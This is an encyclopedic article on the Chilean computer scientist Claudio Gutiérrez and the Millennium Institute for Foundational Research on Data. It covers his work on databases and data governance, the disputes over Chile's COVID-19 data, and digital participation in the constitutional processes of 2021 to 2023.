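# Claudio Gutiérrez and Chile's Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data

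## The founding of the institute and Gutiérrez's place in it, 2018–2019

Claudio Gutiérrez (born 1959) is a computer scientist and full professor at the Universidad de Chile in Santiago. He has been a senior researcher at the Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data (IMFD, after its Spanish name) since it opened in 2018. At the institute, computer scientists work with statisticians, political scientists and communication scholars to study how to store, query and analyse data, and how data affect a society that depends on them. Gutiérrez became known for theoretical work on databases and has since written a good deal about who owns data and who should decide what they are used for. He publishes those views under his own name, with the IMFD as his affiliation, so they are the institute's positions only where it has adopted them.

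### Logic, databases and the semantic web

Gutiérrez's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree in mathematics from the Universidad de Chile (1981), a degree in mathematical logic from the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (1993) and a doctorate in computer science from Wesleyan University in Connecticut (1999). His early papers, which his older *Curriculum Vitae* of about 2014 lists in full, are purely theoretical. Several concern how hard it is for a computer to decide whether an equation between strings of symbols has a solution. In 2000 he showed that for free groups, where every symbol has an inverse that cancels it, the memory needed to decide this grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

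According to *Claudio Gutierrez*, a profile by the national research agency, ANID, he joined the Universidad de Chile the same year and turned to databases and the semantic web. Barceló and Gutierrez explain the semantic web for readers outside the field in *Núcleo Milenio Centro de Investigación de la Web Semántica (CIWS)*. The internet is a physical network of cables and radio links, and the web is a space of information that runs on top of it, like a universal notice board. People can read the board, but a program that fetches a page about a hospital has no representation of what a hospital is. The semantic web project aims to attach that meaning in a form machines can process. Barceló and Gutierrez compare this to building roads through the web and putting up signs, so that a traveller can find the hotels and museums along the way and know what they are. The web is far too large for people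 to do this by hand, so much of it has to be automatic.

The meaning is usually written as short statements in a format called RDF, each with a subject, a relation and an object ("Santiago", "is the capital of", "Chile"). Many such statements form a graph, a network of points and links, and SPARQL is a language for retrieving information from it. In 2004 Gutiérrez, Carlos Hurtado and Alberto Mendelzon published a formal theory of databases of this kind. Two years later Gutiérrez, Jorge Pérez and Marcelo Arenas, who later directed the IMFD, worked out exactly what a SPARQL query means and how much computation it takes to answer, and won a best paper award at the main semantic web conference.

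Gutiérrez was also interested in public records and institutions well before the IMFD existed. In 2003 and 2004 he sat on the committee that designed a Chilean standard for electronic documents, and he later worked on methods for publishing census data. He has co-written a history of computing in Chile between 1961 and 1982, and books on the makers of Chilean science (2008), on education, science and the arts from 1797 to 1843 (2011), and on schooling and social segregation (2012 and 2019).

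### From a nucleus to an institute

The Millennium Science Initiative, the Chilean public programme that funds the IMFD, also supports smaller centres called nuclei. Gutiérrez had already worked in two of them: the Center for Web Research, from 2003 to 2007, and the Center for Semantic Web Research, which his CV dates to 2014–2017. Arenas calls himself the semantic web centre's director in a Coursera biography, and Pablo Barceló, a database theorist then at the Universidad de Chile, signed as co-director. Gutiérrez gives his own rank there as senior researcher, though the article he wrote with Barceló lists him as an associate.

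According to *Centros Científicos de Excelencia* (2020), a book by Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile on the research centres it takes part in, the IMFD grew out of a merger between the semantic web centre and a nucleus that studied statehood and democracy in Latin America. The merged group won a place in the programme's 2018 competition, with funding until 2028 provided it passed a review. Barceló and Gutierrez had named six Universidad de Chile computer scientists in the semantic web centre, including themselves, and all six were on the IMFD's list of researchers at the launch.

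It is unknown whether Gutiérrez helped write the funding bid. Neither the Universidad Católica's book nor the institute's launch article names the people who prepared the bid, and he does not mention working on it in his CV. His years in the earlier centre make some involvement plausible but are not evidence of it.

Noemí Miranda's launch article, *Instituto Milenio Fundamentos de los Datos*, names Gutiérrez as one of three senior researchers, with Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Leopoldo Bertossi. Its list of fifteen associate researchers includes Arenas, who was the institute's director, and Barceló, who was his deputy. Seniority was therefore evidently a research rank that carried no share in running the institute. Juan Reutter has since replaced Barceló as deputy, and Arenas is still director, according to Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile's *Millennium Institute for Foundational Research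 on Data*.

Miranda was the institute's head of communications, so her account is an insider's. She published it in *Revista Bits de Ciencia* Nº17 (2019), the magazine of the Universidad de Chile's computer science department. Gutiérrez and Barceló both sat on the magazine's editorial committee, and Barceló had just given up the editorship after ten years to work on the institute.

### What the institute set out to do

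The IMFD began work in June 2018. The Universidad de Chile and the Universidad Católica host it, and researchers also came from four other universities: Técnica Federico Santa María, Concepción, Talca and Diego Portales. A fifth, Adolfo Ibáñez, had joined by January 2020. About a hundred academics and students attended the first workshop, at Machalí in August 2018. By late 2020 the institute had 36 researchers, seven postdoctoral fellows and more than 100 students.

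The institute's leaders liked to compare data with the atom in physics and the cell in biology, a basic unit that deserves a science of its own. In the Universidad Católica's book, Arenas says he wanted to avoid an arrangement in which a political scientist hands computer scientists a problem and gets an answer back without learning how they reached it, while they never learn what the data were about. He wanted researchers from different disciplines to work together from the start on problems that interested both sides. In *Entrevista a Marcelo Arenas* (2020), an interview with Olmedo and Martínez, he conceded that many other fields should have been included too, but there was not enough money.

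The institute organised its research around five flagship projects, which Arenas and Barceló (2020), in *Chile's New Interdisciplinary Institute for Foundational Research on Data*, describe along much the same lines as Miranda had at the launch:

- A project on complex social problems combines data analysis with the methods of political science to study places in serious conflict or difficulty, at first in Santiago and the southern region of La Araucanía.
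- A project on graph databases develops languages for querying data stored as a network, among them G-CORE, in which both the input and the output of a query are graphs.
- A project on query answering tries to join the algebra behind ordinary database tables to the linear algebra behind data analysis, while keeping the resulting queries cheap enough to compute.
- A project on explainable artificial intelligence looks for ways to work out, and put into understandable terms, why a machine learning system has reached a given inference.
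- A project on robust information structures studies false news and incivility online, and asks whether a system could give people a more accurate view of reality.

Three of the five projects are fairly familiar computer science. The project on social problems was the biggest test of whether the promised mixture of disciplines would work.

### The fieldwork at Quintero bay

Arenas and Barceló use one case to explain that project's method. In 2019 the institute launched a programme called Monitor to produce an annual white paper on public policy problems in four types of "territorial enclave", areas of Chile where social and economic difficulties accumulate. The first coordinated fieldwork took place around Quintero bay, on the central coast. Quintero is one of Chile's "sacrifice zones", a term that originated in the United States under President Nixon. Scholars now use it for places where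 a generally poor population lives alongside industries that depend on coal, oil, gas or nuclear energy.

The researchers began with in-depth interviews to learn how politics and social life worked in the zone, what the main policy problems were, and above all why nobody was dealing with them. The interviews were also meant to help explain how sacrifice zones come about more generally. The institute calls data gathered by qualitative methods "thick data". Such data is slow to collect and covers few people, but interviewers can ask people for their reasons.

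To gauge what the public thought of sacrifice zones, the team then set the interviews beside a large collection of Chilean news stories on the bay. This news database could cover far more ground than any set of interviews, though it could hold only what journalists had chosen to write. Each source was supposed to make up for a weakness in the other. If residents kept describing a problem that the press ignored, for instance, the gap might help to explain why no policy had followed. (The example is an illustration; Arenas and Barceló do not report such a gap.)

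They call the results promising, chiefly because the team learned much about combining thick data with online sources. They do not report the number of interviews, the size of the news database or any findings about Quintero itself. They also do not explain how they inferred public opinion from news coverage, which is a rather indirect measure of it. The published case therefore describes a method at an early stage. The project's other tool was agent-based modelling, a kind of simulation in which many programmed individuals interact under set rules. The researchers drew the key parameters for their simulations from the four enclaves and used them to sketch possible futures for policymakers.

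Arenas and Barceló thank Gutiérrez and Sergio Toro for comments on the article but do not mention Gutiérrez in connection with the fieldwork. The article closes with plans for national data governance.

### Data, Society and Politics

By 2019 the institute had also created an area called "Datos + Sociedad + Política" (Data + Society + Politics) and put Gutiérrez in charge. *Transdisciplina para estudiar la complejidad de los datos*, an article by the institute's communications team in the engineering faculty's magazine, announces this in two sentences.

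The area's task was to bring certain problems into public debate, including ethical work with data, and data law and policy in Chile and abroad. The communications team also named social and gender bias "in this field", which could mean skewed data, a skewed profession or both. They added that the relations between data, society and politics run in more than one direction. Gutiérrez's area was to treat the collection and use of data as political matters in their own right, whereas the flagship project on social problems treats data as a means of studying society. His later writing was much closer to the area's approach.

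No report, event or publication under the area's name has been found, nor any notice of its closing. Arenas and Barceló don't mention it in their 2020 account of the institute. Gutiérrez also leaves it out of his CV, which gives only his rank and the date for the IMFD. In the author's notes to two later essays, *Gobernar el nuevo mundo de los datos* and *Colonialismo de Datos*, he signs only as a senior researcher. The area may have been a heading for public discussion and never a research group with staff and a budget. That would fit the wording of the announcement, but it is a guess based on the lack of any record of the area's work.

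The same announcement introduced a unit for innovation and technology transfer, under Jorge Pérez, to work on data problems from public bodies and companies. By January 2020 the institute had joint projects with the Electoral Service, the government's financial analysis unit and the transport subsecretariat, among others. It had also signed an agreement with the National Statistics Institute to modernise the production of official statistics.

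### After Cambridge Analytica

Gutiérrez spoke publicly about the area's subjects, though not on its behalf. In an article for the same 2019 issue of *Revista Bits de Ciencia* that carried Miranda's launch article, he discussed China's social credit system as a case of ranking people. He was the expert source for an article about social networks and personal data in *Beauchef Magazine* (2019), the Universidad de Chile faculty magazine that also printed the announcement of his area.

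*¿Acepto las condiciones y términos del servicio?* was prompted by the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data for use in campaigns. In it, Gutiérrez told the journalist Ana Gabriela Martínez that social networks turn human relations into something material, which companies can then shape, steer, and even buy or sell. The raw material, he said, is users' data.

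He then drew a distinction between explicit and tacit data that explains why the "I accept" box protects people so poorly. Explicit data are answers to questions, such as a name, an age or a list of friends, and the terms of service generally cover them. Tacit data (he called them "implicit" here) are what a company captures without asking, such as location, pages visited and clicks. According to Gutiérrez, these do not appear in the contracts at all. He gave the example of a telephone company, which can tell how many people pass a given point at a given hour. A bus company would like that information to adjust how many buses it runs, and has to buy it from somebody.

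Asked whether the data belonged to the user or to the company, Gutiérrez answered, "That is where the dispute lies." A user who dislikes one clause of the contract cannot negotiate it and can only refuse the service, which is attractive enough that most people accept. The European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) had applied since May 2018, but Gutiérrez thought it did not go far enough. He thought companies should promise that users can take back whatever they hand over, and should keep no copy, avoid locking the data into a proprietary format and claim no intellectual property in them. His model was Solid, a project by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, in which users choose where their data are stored, who may see them and which applications may use them.

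This standard is demanding, and it fits explicit data better than tacit data. A person can withdraw a list of friends, but a count of people passing a bus stop at eight in the morning combines data from thousands of phones, and it is hard to see what any one owner would withdraw.

### Data as a raw material

Gutiérrez took a different approach to shared data in an undated talk, *Datos como materia prima esencial en el siglo XXI* ("Data as an essential raw material in the 21st century"), whose slides survive. He signed it as a member of the IMFD, which puts it in 2018 or later. He lists Brazil among the countries where people had used data to manipulate voters, probably a reference to the election of October 2018. His long list of successful uses of AI omits chatbots, which suggests a date before the end of 2022.

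He argues that data now exceed the human scale. A gigabyte holds a video, which a person can still make sense of. A terabyte is roughly the size of the Library of Congress, and an exabyte could hold roughly all the words people have ever spoken. The world's data run to zettabytes, each a thousand exabytes. Like Arenas, he compares data to atoms, but where Arenas used the atom to represent an object of study, he says in the talk that data make up a virtual world as atoms make up the material one.

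The talk is built around what he calls the data cycle, which has four stages:

1. generation and capture
2. storage and management
3. integration and processing
4. making the data available and using them

His telephone example includes all four stages. The handset gives off a signal, and the phone company records it. The records go into a database. Software combines them into a count for each place and hour, and the bus company buys the count and changes its timetable. Gutiérrez points out that people have known and studied each stage for centuries. A census goes through the same steps. The new parts, in his view, are the scale, the tacit capture, and processing by machine learning.

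In discussing machine learning, Gutiérrez says an AI application needs neural networks, learning algorithms and training data, the examples from which the system learns. He holds that training data are now "almost more important than the algorithms" because the algorithms for common applications are becoming standard. If every firm can use much the same method, the firm with the better examples has the advantage, which for Gutiérrez explains why companies are so eager for data. The argument is sound for ordinary uses such as recognising objects in pictures, where a standard method exists, but it gives no reason to think that algorithms matter less where researchers are still inventing them. He offers no measurements of the relative importance of data and algorithms.

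If data are that valuable, it matters who owns them, and here he borrows the idea of a public good from economics. A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use takes nothing away from another's, and non-excludable, meaning that it is difficult or impossible to keep anyone from enjoying it. Street lighting is the usual example. Data are non-rival, since a copy leaves the original as it was, but they are often excludable. The telephone company can sell its counts only because it can keep them from those who do not pay. Data on a private server are therefore not a public good, although a law or a policy of open publication could bring them closer to being one.

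In his next slides, Gutiérrez discusses the commons, a resource that its users look after together. He quotes Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom, who wrote in 2006 that any analysis of a commons has to address equity, efficiency and sustainability. Equity concerns whether people take a fair share and contribute equally to the resource's upkeep. Efficiency concerns how best to produce, manage and use it, and sustainability concerns the long-term results. Gutiérrez does not apply these criteria to a case, but they can be applied to the bus timetable. The passengers produce the data and the telephone company takes the payment, which is a problem of equity. It is inefficient that a city planner who cannot afford the counts goes without, since another copy would cost almost nothing. Sustainability could also suffer, because passengers who feel spied on may start to switch off their location over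 the years.

The commons criteria apply to every stage of the cycle, from first capture to final use, whereas a contract between a user and a company covers only those two parties. For Gutiérrez, the main challenge was how people would like to manage and govern these goods throughout the cycle.

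## Data governance and the pandemic, 2020–2021

In his talk on data as a raw material, Gutiérrez mentioned data management and data governance together. He distinguished the two in *Gobernar el nuevo mundo de los datos* ("Governing the new world of data"), an essay he wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic. It appeared in *Pandemia y transformación digital*, issue Nº20 of Revista Bits de Ciencia, for the second half of 2020. According to the magazine's imprint, authors are solely responsible for what they write there, so the essay's attack on two government ministries was Gutiérrez's own and not the institute's.

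### From managing data to governing them

Gutiérrez begins by comparing the way companies treat data to the conquest of the Americas, the California gold rush and the race for oil in the Middle East, where whoever dug up something valuable first won. He wants people to ask who owns data, who regulates them, whether they will run out and whom they might harm, as people can ask of any such resource. But he thinks the comparison with oil falls short. Oil can run out and damage the environment, whereas data have become part of the surroundings that form people, and affect culture, institutions, politics, education, habits and even instincts. Older records, such as letters and newspapers, were few and fixed. Today there is an almost complete digital copy of the material world, along with tools for changing it.

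He draws the contrast with oil too sharply, since cheap fuel also changed where people live and how they travel. The difference is that a social network can influence one person directly, by choosing what to show a user based on what that user did a minute ago, while an oil company has no comparable way to do so. That is enough for his argument, which only requires that companies and governments use data to influence people as well as collect it from them. He offers no evidence for the larger claim about instincts.

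He then turns to the disciplines that work with data, including his own. Statisticians collect data so that they can draw valid inferences. Database researchers store data safely and make them quick to search, librarians organise them by subject, and managers design the way they move through a company. In Gutiérrez's view all these disciplines take data as given and have hardly asked where the data should end up, and he says much the same of AI and machine learning. (Official statisticians might object, since confidentiality has long been one of their rules.)

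For a long time this did little harm, because data served to support a judgement or a piece of research and everyone understood the purpose. Now that companies and governments use data to direct what people do, somebody has to choose the purpose. Gutiérrez distinguishes managing data, which concerns means, from governing it, which concerns ends and who decides them. In a pandemic, for example, getting test results from a laboratory to a ministry by the evening is a problem of management. Whether the police may use those results to refuse someone a travel permit, and who decides that, are problems of government. Gutiérrez notes that some writers prefer "governance", which suggests a less hierarchical arrangement than "government", and he uses both words.

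He finds the same problem at five levels:

- At the personal level, people now produce data as well as consuming them. One of his questions is how much exposure and how much privacy a person would like.
- In public space, above all on the web, he asks how to reconcile necessary surveillance, for example against crime, with people's freedom. He recommends treating these spaces as commons.
- In companies and other organisations, where most of the existing literature belongs, the decisions include who answers for the quality of the data.
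- For a country, the problem is how to balance the economic gains from data against privacy, democracy, public safety and sovereignty. He takes these aims from a Canadian research body, the Centre for International Governance Innovation.
- Between countries, data cross borders easily, which suits transnational companies and makes life difficult for states. He lists no questions here, but an obvious one is who can make rules for a company that operates everywhere.

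Gutiérrez leaves the questions open on purpose, because he wanted only to interest readers in them. He also gives no rule for cases where two levels conflict. For example, a patient may want to keep an infection private, while the country needs to know when the symptoms began to follow the epidemic.

### The charges against the ministries

Gutiérrez considered Chile's COVID-19 data a textbook case of data that nobody governed. He wrote that the ministers of health and science saw the data as a nineteenth-century scientist saw an experimental report, as a treasure to guard from everyone else. He wrote that they had no plan for who should have access or how to improve collection, that they made no effort to anonymise the data, and that there was great confusion about whose data they were and what rights those people had. He also accused the authorities of manipulation and deceit, which he said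 were possible because nobody else could see the data. He gives no figures or documents to support these charges, so they have to be checked against other accounts.

*Una mirada a la cultura de datos en Chile*, a white paper by Arancibia, Araos and colleagues (December 2020), is the fullest account from the government's side. It reviews the work of a data group that the science minister, Andrés Couve, convened that March. Four of the thirteen authors listed a post at one of the two ministries, so they were partly judging their own performance.

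They count 72 data products that the group had published by then, including data on cases, deaths, tests, hospital beds, air quality and people's movements. The files were in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone could copy them, report a mistake or propose a correction. Users made thousands of complete copies, which is hard to reconcile with Gutiérrez's claim that only those in power used the data.

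The number of products, however, says little about how detailed they were. In April the group began by converting the Health Ministry's PDF reports into machine-readable files, which made existing figures easier to use but added no new ones. Pérez writes in *Datos y pandemia en Chile*, which appeared in the same issue as Gutiérrez's essay, that the ministry at first published the age, sex, district, place of treatment and severity of illness for every case. On 18 March 2020 it switched to regional totals, and it had not restored the earlier detail by the time he wrote. Colombia, Argentina and Mexico were publishing records of individual cases.

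Jorge Pérez was an IMFD researcher, and he warns readers that his account is personal. The Consejo para la Transparencia, the public body that oversees access to government information, had no such stake and also found gaps. In June 2020 it judged that the government had only partly followed its recommendations (Consejo para la Transparencia, 2020). The figures on deaths gave region and age group but not gender, and those on hospital patients did not separate public from private hospitals. The Consejo's *Actualización de identificación de brechas* (2020) still listed gaps at the end of December.

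The missing detail mattered for controlling the epidemic. Arenas, the institute's director, told Revista Bits de Ciencia that without the date of a patient's first symptoms, a modeller cannot tell when that person began to infect others. Comparing the time from first symptoms to test result across districts would also have shown where health services were collapsing. He gave the example of San Ramón, a district of Santiago that recorded no cases throughout March while the virus spread around it. He took this to mean that San Ramón had undetected cases.

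Government bodies did not always share data with each other either. La Región Hoy reported that the Comptroller General, Chile's public auditor, found a police website issuing lockdown permits without access to the Health Ministry's list of infected people. More than 2,000 infected people received permits. Linking the website to the list would have meant giving the police medical information, and Gutiérrez says somebody must have the authority to make that kind of decision. He was right that the Health Ministry withheld detailed case records, but wrong to suggest that the government kept everything to itself.

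His charge that nobody tried to anonymise the data is mistaken as worded. His own institute had built a system to do so automatically, as Arenas explained in the interview. Pérez adds that the Health Ministry's statistics department, DEIS, had regularly published anonymous records of individual deaths since June. The ministry failed to extend this to living patients, though Arenas thought it could have done so safely. He said that a patient's key dates would not identify anyone, although a full travel history might.

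The charge of confusion over rights has the best support, because the officials largely concede it. Arancibia and colleagues write that the group gained access to data in a hurry, without protocols, and through the goodwill of individuals. Only two departments of the Health Ministry could see sensitive data, with strict limits on sharing it even within the state. The rules for public and private data also differed in ways that were often unclear. Arancibia and colleagues find it paradoxical that citizens demanded raw epidemiological data from the state in the name of transparency, yet accepted that telephone companies would hand over only processed data, under private agreements.

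Chile's Comptroller's office (Contraloría General de la República, 2021) ruled that the Health Ministry recorded whether COVID-19 patients belonged to an indigenous people, but that no law required it to publish statistics on indigenous patients.

### Misleading figures and the question of intent

Manipulation is the most serious charge, and much of the evidence for it concerns definitions. Pérez explains that the Health Ministry counted patients as "recovered" two weeks after they fell ill, even if they were on a ventilator. Officials said that "recovered" meant people who could no longer infect others. Since some test results took more than two weeks, a patient could in principle go from "suspected" to "recovered" without ever appearing as an active case.

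The dispute over deaths was worse. Mediabanco's *Ministro Mañalich garantiza transparencia de reportes COVID-19* records that the health minister, Jaime Mañalich, defended a method that compared death certificates with the register of positive PCR laboratory tests for the virus. This left out people whose doctors had diagnosed COVID-19 without a positive test. In early June officials added about 700 deaths after a "change of methodology", and explained three different methods in one week, one of which relied on searching death certificates for keywords. Mañalich resigned on 13 June. MercoPress (2020) reported that Chile had told the World Health Organization of more than 5,000 deaths, while the government was publicly reporting more than 3,000. By 18 June the daily count had reached 3,841 deaths, while the DEIS count was 7,144.

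The ministry therefore had a much higher figure than the one it gave the public. But counting only confirmed cases is a defensible rule, and Mañalich had stated it openly. He had also asked the Comptroller General to audit the sources on deaths, according to La Tercera's *Muertes por Covid-19*. That request is some evidence against concealment, although it may also have helped him answer his critics. When Pérez wrote, prosecutors were still investigating whether officials had concealed key information.

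In *Reflexión foro Gobernanza de datos y políticas de transparencia*, Bustos Carrasco, a master's student at the Universidad de Chile, describes a Comptroller's report on the handling of pandemic data but does not say whether it was the audit that Mañalich had requested. By this account, one body entered its PCR test data in an Excel file and sent it to another, which created its own file, and the first body then retyped the data into a third. The account is second-hand, but it suggests how official figures could unintentionally disagree. Problems of this kind lasted into 2021, when Minsal, the Health Ministry, acknowledged to the news organisation CIPER that its data still differed from those of some laboratories, though by much less than before.

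The record shows that the Health Ministry published misleading figures and kept a higher death count from the public. Gutiérrez alleged deliberate deceit, but the record does not establish that.

He also blamed the Health and Science ministries equally, though the evidence against the Science Ministry is weaker. Couve publicly rejected the journalist Alejandra Matus's claim that there were more deaths than the official figures explained, without showing the data behind his position. Matus published her data a few days later. But Arenas, who had more reason than most to complain, said the Science Ministry had tried to help. He thought the Health Ministry and the rest of the government disliked the Science Ministry's gloomy forecasts and had trouble listening to a ministry that was still new. Couve later wrote a foreword to *Datos de interés público*, a document on options for governing such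 data, which acknowledges that the same problems affect most categories of data in Chile.

### The institute's place in the data group

Couve himself had chosen Arenas for the group, according to the computer science department of the Universidad Católica (DCC UC). The department announced that the group's first model had estimated daily infections with up to 98% precision. That figure presumably compares the model with reported cases, since nobody knew the true number of infections.

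In the interview with Revista Bits de Ciencia, Arenas says that two Health Ministry departments, epidemiology and DEIS, were to supply the data. The IMFD would build a platform to organise, anonymise and publish them, and several research centres would use them to model the epidemic. The public was to have the same data as the modellers. The ministry's disease register, Epivigila, held more than 170 variables for each patient, as far as Arenas could remember.

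The institute never received the data it needed and left the group. Arenas said that without the data it could not take a useful part in discussions or decisions. Unlike Gutiérrez, he partly blamed the scientists. He said they had assumed they could walk into a ministry and solve its problems, when handling data there was as much a social process as a technical one. He also thought it understandable that a hospital would put treating a patient ahead of managing information.

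### Five commitments

Arenas and Barceló set out the institute's plans in their 2020 article, *Chile's New Interdisciplinary Institute for Foundational Research on Data*. They wanted its research to serve "an integrated Chilean data infrastructure and governance", and committed it to working on five points in the coming years. Some of these points are similar to ideas in Gutiérrez's essay.

| Commitment by Arenas and Barceló | Closest point in Gutiérrez's essay |
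|---|---|
| Improve the way the government collects data | He faults the ministers for having no plan to improve collection, and also asks who has the authority to collect |
| Provide unified access to curated data, in a form that others can audit | He asks who may have access and how, but proposes no unified system and does not discuss audits |
| Define degrees of access, weighing transparency against privacy | He asks how much exposure a person wants, and counts privacy and an open society among a country's aims |
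| Improve the analysis of data and make it transparent and auditable | He asks what rules apply to combining data and who has rights over the results |
| Make this infrastructure one of the first places to apply the institute's own algorithms and techniques | Nothing comparable |

The overlap is greatest on degrees of access, which is a question of government in Gutiérrez's sense. The other four commitments mostly concern management, or how the state should handle data it already has good reason to hold. Arenas and Barceló do not say who would set the degrees of access. Gutiérrez wants countries, communities and individuals to decide such things for themselves, but he proposes no procedure either.

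Auditing is the most useful idea in the article that is missing from the essay. Arenas explained it in his interview using the count of deaths. If the authorities publish the individual records and the steps of the calculation, anyone can repeat it. People may still disagree about whether a death without a positive test should count, but they can check that the official number follows from the stated rule. Publishing the records and steps would have removed much of the confusion of June 2020, whatever the ministry's intentions.

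The last commitment gives the institute an interest of its own, because it would help shape a national system while supplying techniques for it. Arancibia and colleagues proposed a system similar to the unified one, run by a central organisation with clear powers, and saw the coming debate on a new constitution as an opportunity to create it.

Arenas and Barceló thank Gutiérrez at the end of the article, which shows that they consulted him but not that he wrote any of it or which passages he commented on. Parts of the closing paragraphs sound like him. Arenas and Barceló call data the most basic support of a "virtual world", and promise to work on the social, political and ethical practices that people should observe there. Gutiérrez described data in much the same way in his talk, which may have come before or after the article. His comments could explain the resemblance, but so could his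 years of working alongside both men.

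## Digital technology and the constitutional process, 2020–2023

The constitutional debate began with protests over a rise in Santiago's metro fares in October 2019. As Espinoza Chacoff (2024) recounts in *¿Fuerza organizacional o influencia económica?*, the protests grew into a national movement against inequality, and a year later 78.3% of voters chose to replace the constitution written under the dictator Augusto Pinochet. An elected Constitutional Convention of 155 members drafted a new text between July 2021 and July 2022. Voters rejected it in September 2022 and rejected a second draft, written by a different body, in December 2023.

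### The technological temptation

Gutiérrez entered this debate before the Convention existed, with his essay "La tentación tecnológica" ("The technological temptation"). It appeared in *Tecnologías digitales y proceso constituyente*, the issue of Revista Bits de Ciencia for the first half of 2020. He signed it as a senior researcher at the IMFD, but the argument is his own. At the time, people all over Chile were holding open meetings, known as *cabildos*, on how they wanted to live together, and several politicians and entrepreneurs had offered digital platforms to collect their views.

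Gutiérrez, in *La tentación tecnológica*, limits himself to one side of democracy, the way people make decisions. He takes five criteria from the American political scientist Robert Dahl and treats them as a minimum:

- **Effective participation:** everyone has an equal chance to make their views known to others.
- **Equality in voting:** everyone has an equal chance to vote when the decision comes.
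- **Enlightened understanding:** everyone has a chance to learn about the alternatives and their consequences.
- **Control of the agenda:** the people themselves choose what to discuss and how.
- **Inclusion:** every adult has all of these rights.

In his view, digital tools are most useful for helping people understand the issues. Social networks have become almost an alternative press, and some websites help voters compare candidates' programmes. But people need time and education to use this material, as well as a device and an internet connection. Social networks also spread false news, which one of the institute's flagship projects was studying, and let campaigns send different, even contradictory, messages to different groups of voters.

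Gutiérrez is more doubtful about participation. In theory anyone can publish an opinion, but attention follows a power law, in which a few items get most of it and a great many get almost none. He asks what an unknown person's tweet counts for beside the front page of *El Mercurio*, one of Chile's main newspapers, and what an opinion on a platform is worth if those in government ignore it. He also points out that computer scientists had not yet agreed that secure electronic voting was possible. He thought online systems could not establish who was voting or rule out manipulation.

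Control of the agenda matters most to Gutiérrez, and he thinks no platform can provide it. A computer can count support for ten proposals, but somebody has to choose the proposals. He compared this to planning a life, in which a person weighs family ties, the job market, physical limits, desires and long-term plans. The options can't all be listed or measured on a single scale. He added that computers were still very bad at combining such different levels of reasoning. That remark is now dated, because language models can draft a plausible agenda from mixed material, but a good draft does not settle who has the right to set the agenda.

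On inclusion, he attacks the idea that political problems are so complex that experts should solve them with "inputs" from the public. This leaves people no role except to answer questions, and he complains that consultation platforms are often treated as democracy itself.

Gutiérrez thinks digital tools cannot solve the problem of democracy, despite the "temptation" to conclude from their power that they can, because democracy has a purpose as well as a procedure. He adapts a saying that the purpose of a voting system is to convince the loser, not to name the winner. Software can count preferences accurately without convincing the losers. Citizens should come away believing that they all made the decision together, so that even those who disagreed will treat it as their own.

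One of Gutiérrez's examples is Chilecracia, a site that the entrepreneur César Hidalgo launched days after the protests began to rank public demands. It ranked a new constitution rather low, although anyone watching the protests could see how much people wanted one. Another is the constitutional process that President Michelle Bachelet began in her second term. Soto Barrientos, Fuentes Bravo and Millaleo Hernández (2024), in *Crowdlaw y parlamento digital en procesos de creación de normas*, report that the process's website received 90,804 individual responses in 2016. Participants could not see how their answers had affected the draft that went to Congress in 2018, and neither of the later constitutional processes used the results.

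The essay is persuasive about these limits, but no technology could meet its standard. Few people who build participation platforms expect them to replace politics. A fairer test is whether a platform can give citizens some influence they would otherwise lack, and the Convention soon provided such a test.

### How a citizen's proposal reached the Convention

The Convention's Digital Platform for Popular Participation began taking proposals in November 2021. Its main feature was the popular initiative, a constitutional article that any person or group could propose. Vial Solar and Vargas Maldonado (2022), in *Mecanismos de participación popular en la Convención*, and Espinoza Chacoff describe the procedure:

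1. The proposer joined a public register and filled in a form, online or on paper, with the reasons for the proposal, a short account of who was behind it and a draft of the article.
2. The Convention's staff checked that the proposal dealt with a constitutional matter and respected the human rights treaties Chile had ratified. They then published it on the platform.
3. Chileans aged 16 or over could log in with the state's digital identity, Clave Única, and sign the proposals they supported. According to Radio Antillanca, each person could submit up to seven proposals and support up to seven.
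4. A proposal with 15,000 signatures from at least four regions went to one of the Convention's seven thematic commissions, on the same terms as a proposal from the Convention's own members.
5. The commission debated it and voted, and the full Convention decided whether any of it entered the draft.

The second process, in 2023, used the same mechanism with a lower threshold. Soto Barrientos and colleagues give figures for both:

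| | Convention, 2021–2022 | Second process, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals submitted | 6,105 | 1,602 |
| Proposals published | 2,496 | 1,306 |
| Signatures required | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Proposals that qualified for debate | 78 | 31 |
| People taking part | 1,005,771 | 236,474 |
| Proposals in the final draft | 10 | 0 |

The 78 include one from the Afro-descendant tribal people, which needed only 1,500 signatures. Other sources report that 980,332 people gave 2,809,751 signatures, or nearly three each. The larger count of people probably includes everyone who registered, even those who never signed anything. Espinoza Chacoff also counts 13 successful proposals, while Soto Barrientos and colleagues count ten.

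### What the platform changed

Advocates of digital participation argue that it lets far more people take part, wherever they live and however little time they have. The Convention's experience supports them. People in every region signed initiatives. The Convention also invited people to hold cabildos and send in the results, but Vial Solar and Vargas Maldonado count only 327 of these meetings and could verify none in four of Chile's sixteen regions.

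Barraza, in *Participación digital y plataformas en el contexto del proceso constituyente*, suggests two reasons besides convenience. Many people never heard about the cabildos, and nobody could tell how the meetings would affect a text whose articles the Convention had already largely approved. An initiative, by contrast, was guaranteed a debate if it gathered 15,000 signatures. This guarantee was a political decision that the software only implemented.

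The meetings were also harder to use. The Secretaría Ejecutiva de Participación Ciudadana, which the two main universities formed to run participation in the second process, reviewed 52 earlier exercises in its *Recopilación de procesos participativos previos* (2023). It found that the variety of methods and topics after 2019 had scattered the information and made it hard to bring into the official debate. For the Convention's first batch of cabildos, analysts sorted the records by topic and extracted the verbs to find out what people wanted done. This method can show that many people asked the state to guarantee health care, but not what they would give up for it. Gutiérrez thought an agenda requires weighing such trade-offs.

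The initiatives gave citizens some control of the agenda. According to La Región Hoy, the 78 that qualified joined 940 proposals from Convention members and 248 from indigenous peoples. This is consistent with Gutiérrez's concession that platforms might help implement such a process, but he gave little hint of how much that help could matter. He also generalized too broadly about verifying identity. A petition system can check each signatory against a state register because it does not need to hide who signed what. A secret ballot is much harder because the system must confirm that a person may vote without recording how they voted.

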